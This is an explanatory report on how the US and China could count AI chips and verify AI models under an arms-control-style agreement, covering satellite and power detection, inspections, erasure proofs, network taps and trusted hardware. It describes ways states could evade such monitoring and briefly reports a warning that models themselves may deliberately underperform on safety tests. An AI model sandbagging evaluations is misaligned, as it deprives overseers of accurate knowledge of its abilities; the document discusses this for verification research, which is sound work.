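Sales records show that chips exist, but often not where they are. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, based on building permits, company documents and satellite images. Governments could raise that share by requiring every operator to register, although an operator that wants to hide its computing power might not comply.

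Data centres need a lot of cooling, and satellites can photograph the equipment on the roof or beside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten compare clusters of three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and supermarkets |
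| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

In one cited test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night. A utility would notice that, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. A cluster drawing 0.1 megawatts would look like one of millions of ordinary commercial customers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state tried to hide its chips, nobody could rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

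### Inspectors, signal delays and insiders

Inspectors could visit registered data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If a company registers a million chips and 10,000 are missing, inspectors who ask to see 300 at random have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is gone. If only 1,000 are missing, the chance is 26%.

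*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a less invasive check, in which a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. The method is new. It could confirm that a registered chip was still in the right country, but it could not find a disconnected chip, because it works only on chips that reply.

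Insiders may be the best source on an unregistered cluster. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical reports on leading models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many people who would know about a secret project, including builders and suppliers. If each of 300 people independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody would is 78%. With 30 people, it falls to 14%. A government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues also expect AI systems to take over some of the work, leaving fewer people who could report it.

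### Checking what the chips are doing

Counting chips settles only part of what a rival would want to know. Baker and colleagues assume that companies would declare both the large clusters they own and the work they do on them. An inspector then has to answer four questions:

- Did the declared work really take place as described?
- Do the declared models, data and code obey the rules?
- Did the declared clusters do any other work?
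- Are there any undeclared clusters?

A chip inventory helps mainly with the last question, although inspectors also need it to know how much activity the declared work should account for. A state planning to cheat would choose the violation inspectors were least likely to catch. If they had a 90% chance of catching any of the first three kinds of violation but only a 30% chance of finding a secret cluster, the state would build a secret cluster.

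Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, and a verifier could in principle use any one of them to answer all four questions. They consider only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Unsolved technical problems; existing chips may need replacing |
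| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work explains all the activity; trusted computers rerun samples of it | Unsolved technical problems; sensors and trusted computers still to be built |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Ready to implement, but of uncertain effectiveness |
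| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Used in other fields; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepts and hacking | Already in use; effectiveness unclear |

The technical layers would reveal the most but are the least ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. They found that researchers with small budgets had repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws in finished chips, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

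To find undeclared clusters, Baker and colleagues rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory to their destruction, with inspectors checking a random sample along the way. They treat satellite images and visits to suspected sites only as supplements, because a state could put a data centre underground or spread its work over many small ones. Another option is to build chips that stop working without regular permission, so that a hidden cluster would soon become useless. Neither approach deals easily with chips that companies have already bought, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, but they suggest investigators could trace many of these.

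Under their framework, a rule could take effect before all six layers are in place. States could begin with declarations, whistleblowers and interviews, which need relatively little preparation, and add the technical layers later. Until then, they could be reasonably confident of catching a project that involved hundreds of people, but much less confident of catching a small, well-guarded one.

### A draft agreement that starts at 16 chips

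Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose much stricter rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, and fear that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop AI from advancing towards that level, possibly for decades.

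The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, but could do smaller ones freely. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the draft would prohibit training another model on that scale. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because algorithms keep improving, so the same amount of computing produces more capable systems over time.

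The monitoring would apply to clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about half a million dollars. At an assumed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and five years to reach 10^24. Larger clusters would get there much sooner. Other proposals set the limit at 10^25 or 10^27, which makes a great difference to how long a hidden cluster would need to break it:

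| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

A limit of 10^24 operations needs a nearly complete baseline, because a cluster that fits in a shipping container could break the limit in less than a year. Satellites cannot provide that baseline for clusters so small. If the limit were 10^27, inspectors could miss several clusters of 1,000 chips without much danger.

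A low limit also makes declared data centres harder to check. Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days, and inspectors can account for their activity to within 5%. The unexplained 5% could include about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, more than the draft allows for a single run. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that runs on thousands of chips, and warn that small violations could go undetected within the margin of error.

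Scher and colleagues would have intelligence and police agencies locate existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. The coalition would gather the chips into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. If inspectors could not establish what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Limits on declared chips could therefore begin before the technology for monitoring their work was ready, because it is much easier to verify that a data centre has no power than what it is computing. Switching the chips off would also stop any lawful work they had been doing.

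The search for hidden chips would take longer. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the coalition tracked every new chip, it would need to do this search only once, when the agreement began. They consider the search the part of the scheme most likely to fail. Scher and colleagues propose building up to the full agreement in stages, and accept that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

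### Counting while the stock grows

The main argument for an immediate freeze is that the stock keeps growing while it is being counted. If the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 grow by 2.6 times in 2026, there will be about 42 million at the end of the year, and the stock will be growing by about 3.4 million a month. For comparison, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the leading AI developers, probably had fewer than 4 million between them at the end of 2025. If growth continued at the same rate, negotiators who spent 2027 establishing a baseline would end the year with about 108 million to control.

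Scher and colleagues add that the task may become harder. More companies may learn to make advanced chips, and more of the chips will spread around the world. Better algorithms would make any hidden chips more useful, whereas an old warhead needs maintenance just to keep working.

Governments could freeze AI chip production without knowing how many chips already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten think a halt would be feasible because so few factories make the chips, and they think nobody could currently build a secret factory for the most advanced ones. A state that joined a production freeze would keep all its chips and could start buying again if its rival cheated. It would therefore risk less than a state that destroyed missiles before anyone had counted the other side's.

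However, a freeze would preserve a large American lead. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Beijing would probably object to this, as it does to equal cuts in nuclear weapons. It would also have to let foreigners confirm that the factories supplying Huawei had stopped.

A freeze would do nothing about chips a state had already hidden. If a million H100-equivalents were missing from the count, their owner could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in under an hour, and one of 10^27 in about a month. An honest state that had stopped training would then be at a serious disadvantage, even though it had kept its chips.

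Growth also makes counting easier in one respect, because most of the computing power that will exist in a year will come from chips that have not been made yet. If inspectors recorded every new chip as it left the factory, and the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, they would know the origin and first destination of 62% of the world's compute after one year and 85% after two. One million hidden chips would fall from 2.4% of the stock at the end of 2026 to 0.9% a year later. The smaller share would matter under a treaty that compared the two countries' totals, but not under a limit on training runs, because the same chips could break that limit just as quickly as before.

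Governments therefore have good reason to start tracking new chips now, whether they plan to freeze production or count first. If they later agree on a high limit for training, the existing records may be good enough to begin. With a limit as low as 10^24, they would have to search for small hidden clusters and could never be sure they had found them all.

### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

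In August 2026 the security publication War on the Rocks published *Proving the Negative*, an article on the lessons of arms control for AI by Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada. Daley (2026) argues that progress on one verification problem can make another worse. His example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Neither country would have to stop, but each would have warning of what the other was doing.

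Besides showing compliance, records of chip use may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its equipment is and how quickly the state could turn its data centres to military work. A government may therefore release only limited data, such as monthly totals. But a cluster of 10,000 H100s could break a limit of 10^24 operations in three days, and its operator might pass this off as ordinary work. A rival government would ask for daily figures, and politicians who opposed the agreement would say nothing less was adequate. Daily figures would reveal more, so the first government would have even more reason to refuse.

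Better analysis would not necessarily help, because an AI system that is good at finding prohibited training in power readings may also be good at finding secrets in them. The inspected state has to consider what its rival could learn from the stored data years later, with better tools.

This is the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, with the added problem that advances in monitoring technology keep changing the trade-off. Daley also draws on the test ban talks of 1963, when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was prepared to accept, not a scientific finding. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

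Baker and colleagues' partial answer is to analyse the sensitive data on computers that both sides have secured, and release only a small result, such as whether a training run complied. If this worked, the inspecting government could use better analysis without seeing more data. Daley accepts that such methods could limit what inspectors learn, but doubts that anyone has shown them to work across a whole agreement against a determined state. The methods also cannot stop intelligence agencies from combining the results with satellite images and other information.

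His argument applies much more strongly to monitoring what chips do than to counting them. Baker and colleagues consider lists of data centres less sensitive than records of their use, and researchers have already published the locations of many large sites. A full list could still help an enemy choose targets, as Khrushchev feared in 1961, but Baker and colleagues point out that the two superpowers eventually told each other where their nuclear bases were. A state still worried about this could commit to its chip registry with a hash tree and reveal the entries gradually, as researchers have proposed for warheads.

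Daley wants governments to make the monitoring "filterable", so that the inspected state can check what information inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He also wants American and Chinese experts to test the methods together before their governments settle on negotiating positions. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades, and he thinks AI is changing too quickly to wait that long. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that the United States could start sooner by using its existing export controls to try out methods that a later agreement could adopt. Such trials would show whether the equipment works, but not whether China would accept it.

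### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

In September 2026, after weeks of calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter AI regulation, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The main difference is that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while Beijing uses "AI".

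On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the two countries would keep competing. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they had discussed AI and agreed that guardrails were good, The Korea Times reported.

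An incident channel would let one government warn the other about an AI system that had got out of control, without either having to say how many chips it owned. Shared testing methods would help check declared models but would not reveal undeclared ones. A compute baseline would require the two governments to exchange lists of data centres and chip production, and to let each other check them. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

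## Why stocks of AI models are harder to count

Two governments that had counted each other's chips might also agree to delete their most dangerous AI models. Each would then want to know which models the other had kept. A trained model is mainly a file of numbers, called weights. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet and can be copied in 20 seconds over a link carrying 400 gigabits a second.

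The idea of retained forces does not fit an AI model file well. A state that scraps 999 of its 1,000 missiles has one left, but if it deletes 999 of its 1,000 copies of a model, it can make them all again in under six hours over a single link. A rival that watches it destroy one copy, or 999, therefore learns nothing useful about what remains.

A rival needs to know whether the state has any copy of a model and how many copies its chips can run at once. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) suggests that chips are the AI equivalent of the uranium and plutonium in bombs, because anyone can copy a model or carry it across a border. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* similarly distinguishes chips, which governments can physically control, from data and algorithms, which are easy to copy.

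### What a hash can prove about a model

A state can commit to a model by handing over a hash of its weights, as it can with a list of warheads. If inspectors later compute the same hash from a file in a data centre, they know that the file is an exact copy of the declared model. They do not learn how many other copies exist, because every exact copy has the same hash and copying leaves the original unchanged.

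Tags could help expose hidden warheads but not hidden copies of an AI model, because copying a file also copies any mark inside it. A complete ban would make any copy found after the deadline a violation, as with missiles under the INF Treaty. However, copies would be harder to find than missiles, because a drive holding a model can fit in a drawer, while inspectors looking for an SS-20 could start with buildings large enough to hold one.

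Further training makes a banned model hard to recognise even when inspectors find it. Slightly changing one of the trillion weights gives the file a new hash, even though the model behaves much as before. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses secure records of every change to a model, which could show that one model is a slightly altered version of another. Such records would be useful because developers often modify a model between outside testing and release, but they would not cover a copy that somebody had taken out of the recorded system.

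A state might offer to make a model safer instead of deleting it. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof that the owner of a secret model has altered it in an agreed way to make it forget certain data. The proof does not show that the owner deleted the original, so a state could prove that it had altered a dangerous model and still keep the earlier version on another disk.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the heavier burden of proof for negative claims as one of the main difficulties of AI agreements. One such claim is that no other copy of a model exists. Finding a single copy would disprove it, but inspectors could not prove it no matter how many disks they searched without finding one.

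### What a proof of erasure can show

Inspectors can at least confirm that a particular device no longer holds a model. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes the simplest method, in which they send the device a random string as long as its entire writable memory and ask for it back. The device has to store the string to return it, which leaves no room for anything else.

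Sending that much data can be slow. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, propose a method in which the device generates the filler itself:

1. The inspectors send a short random seed, from which the device computes enough values to fill its memory.
2. The inspectors ask for the values at randomly chosen places.
3. The device has to answer each question too quickly to recompute a missing value or fetch it from a distant accomplice.

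If an operator hides a one-terabyte model on a server with 15 terabytes of disk space, a fifteenth of the filler must be missing, and 50 random questions about the filler have a 97% chance of hitting at least one gap.

Earlier methods required inspectors to cut the device off from all communication, because another device could otherwise store the filler and respond in its place. With the method of Bursuc and colleagues, inspectors only need to ensure that any other device that could help is further away than the one being checked.

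The engineering firm Amodo Design tried this approach on AI hardware. According to the firm's *Memory Wipes*, its processor could compute about 41,000 hashes in the millisecond allowed for an answer, so the firm arranged the filler so that producing any missing value would take at least 65,536 hashes. The firm estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's GB200 servers would take 43 minutes. Wiping the disks as well could take more than 24 hours, because they write slowly. The firm expects to leave less than one gibibyte unwiped, about a thousandth of the size of the model in the example.

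Inspectors would have to wipe every connected device at the same time, or the operator could move the model from one to another. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo Design has not yet worked out how to wipe it. Even if inspectors wiped a whole data centre, they could not tell whether someone had already taken a copy off site.

Proofs of erasure therefore cannot show that a state has given up a model. Amodo Design instead proposes using them to help confirm that servers do only the work their operator declares. Regular wipes could disrupt a secret training run by erasing its progress, unless the operator had saved it elsewhere.

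### Whether a data centre runs only declared models

Inspectors have a better chance of checking what known chips are doing. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a 2026 working draft, proposes a form of the network taps that Baker and colleagues describe. These taps would send foreign inspectors only hashes of the traffic, while the operator would keep the data.

Under the scheme in *If you can't trust then verify*, the inspectors would choose an output thousands of times a day and ask the operator to reproduce it. The operator would send the original input to a secure audit room inside the data centre, where computers would repeat the calculation. If an undeclared model had produced the output, running the declared model should give a different result, and the hashes would not match.

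If one output in 10,000 comes from an undeclared model and inspectors check 5,000 random outputs a day, they have a 39% chance of catching at least one of its outputs on the first day and a 97% chance within a week.

The working draft proposes a design that would fit existing chips, with a target cost of less than 10% of that of the hardware it monitors. But a mismatch could come from a software fault or a cosmic ray, so the two governments would need an agreed way to tell errors from cheating. Someone would also have to guard the taps. The draft proposes that each side use its own equipment to check the other's, because researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with very simple chips.

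*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) designs a tap for sites with 100,000 or more AI chips. It focuses on services that answer outside customers' requests, and does not restrict what people could hide in those requests. Neither design deals with secret data centres. An earlier version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), calls preventing undeclared computing "fully outside of the scope".

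*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious approach, adding a secure processor to each AI chip. These processors would issue receipts showing which data the chip processed and how. Experts disagree widely about whether rival states could rely on such hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

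### Whether the tested model is the one in use

An agreement might allow a state to use any model that passes a safety test. A cheating state could then submit a weaker model for testing and use a stronger one. To prevent this, inspectors could run the test in a trusted execution environment, hardware that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and produces a signed record of the code it loaded.

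The test would work roughly as follows:

1. Both sides approve the testing program.
2. The developer loads the model into the isolated environment, which computes a hash of the weights and code.
3. The program runs the test and releases only the result, with the hash signed by a secret key built into the chip.
4. Data centres later produce signed hashes of the models they are running, and inspectors compare these with the hash from the test.

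The developer can keep the weights secret, and the inspectors their test questions. Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considered the problem mostly solved in principle in November 2024. In practice, Nvidia's version for the H100 worked on only one chip at a time and was not designed to withstand advanced physical attacks. In March 2026, MIRI's *Summary* of their work still warned that existing chips might not be secure enough against states.

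Gloria Z explains why the threat is greater under a treaty than in ordinary business. The state under inspection holds the chips and can take them apart to extract their keys. Inspectors also have to trust the companies that install the keys, such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia, because anyone with a chip's key could sign a false report without having the chip. All three companies are American, so China would have to trust that the US government had not obtained their keys.

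The signed record may also leave out settings that change how the model behaves. If an omitted setting can turn off a safety filter, inspectors could see the right hash on a system running without the filter.

Gloria Z sees a larger gap even if the chips are secure. A machine can run the approved model in one isolated environment and a different model in another. The first environment would produce accurate reports, and inspectors might not know about the second. If a data centre with 10,000 chips diverted 1% of its computing power in this way, it could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty, 10^24 operations, in about 100 days. Inspectors could look for signs of the diverted computing in power and network records. They could also give a chip a calculation that it can finish in time only if the declared weights are already in its memory.

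A test may understate a model's abilities even when inspectors have confirmed which model took it. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers, or the models themselves, may deliberately underperform, and that testers may fail to bring out a model's full abilities. If the public can use the model, inspectors can later repeat the test on the public version and compare the answers.

### Whether a hidden model has chips to run on

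A hidden file is of little use without hardware to run it. Suppose one copy of the trillion-weight model needs 16 H100s, which together have 1.28 terabytes of memory. The roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025 could then run about a million copies. A secret cluster of 100,000, the largest that Koopmanschap and Barten thought a state might hide, could run about 6,000.

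Whether 6,000 copies are too many depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. They would be a small addition to the world's AI workforce, but a single copy might be enough to plan a cyberattack. An incomplete count of chips would therefore be a much smaller problem for an agreement meant to prevent mass use than for one meant to prevent any use.

Scher and Thiergart think keeping the weights in a few closely monitored data centres is the most promising way to know where every copy is running. Slow outside connections would help, since a one-terabyte copy of the weights would take almost 12 days to leave at one megabyte a second. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying out drives, and the security would have to work against the state that runs the site. The controls would also have to be in place before training began, because nobody could rule out earlier copies of an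 existing model.

Scher and Thiergart gave rough estimates in 2024 of how long the main methods would take to develop, and rated all of them as moderately feasible:

| What inspectors would confirm | Development time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The same model is trained, tested and used | 1–4 years | Existing chips may not be secure enough |
| Weights never leave their data centre | 1–5 years | The state running the site may help to remove them |
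| AI chips run only approved models | 2–6 years | Nearly all relevant chips need secure controls |

### Weights that anyone can download

None of these methods can recover weights that a developer has published. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, and people around the world downloaded them. Governments could not find and delete every copy. Rivals would learn almost nothing from a state's declaration that it had a copy, because they would already assume it did.

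Governments could still try to control the hardware, but Scher and Thiergart think this would be very difficult if a model needed more than 64 advanced chips, and probably infeasible if it ran on consumer computers. If it ran much more slowly on those computers, controls on data centres could still limit its use. But owners of the weights can retrain the model to ignore its safety rules, and MIRI says no existing defence can stop a determined attacker from getting around those rules.

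If governments wait to verify chips before restricting publication, they will not be able to recall any model weights published in the meantime, whereas they can still count and scrap a missile built during negotiations. A ban on publishing certain models could start without a chip inventory, because publication is visible to everyone, though investigators might still struggle to identify who was responsible for an anonymous leak.

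### Limits on possession and limits on use

If governments want to limit the models each side has, they should first establish how much computing power each side has. They cannot verify a baseline of model copies, however long they wait, but they can improve their count of chips and use it to estimate how many copies a rival could run in secret.

Deleting models first would also do little to prevent breakout, because a state that kept its data, code and chips could train a replacement. At the speed assumed for the draft treaty, 10,000 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about 12 days. A larger model would take longer.

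An agreement on how models are used could begin sooner. For example, the United States and China could require companies to test a model before offering it to the public. Inspectors could check the declared data centres and try the public service themselves, without first proving that no other copies of the model existed. The rule would not stop a government from secretly using an untested model, and Scher and Thiergart expect AI research and cyber operations to be particularly hard to detect from outside. *Verification for International AI Governance* also predicts severe political obstacles to rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

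A ban on secret use would therefore need an account of computing power, for the same reason a ban on possession would. Even a very good account of data-centre chips would not be enough if the banned model could run on a few ordinary computers.
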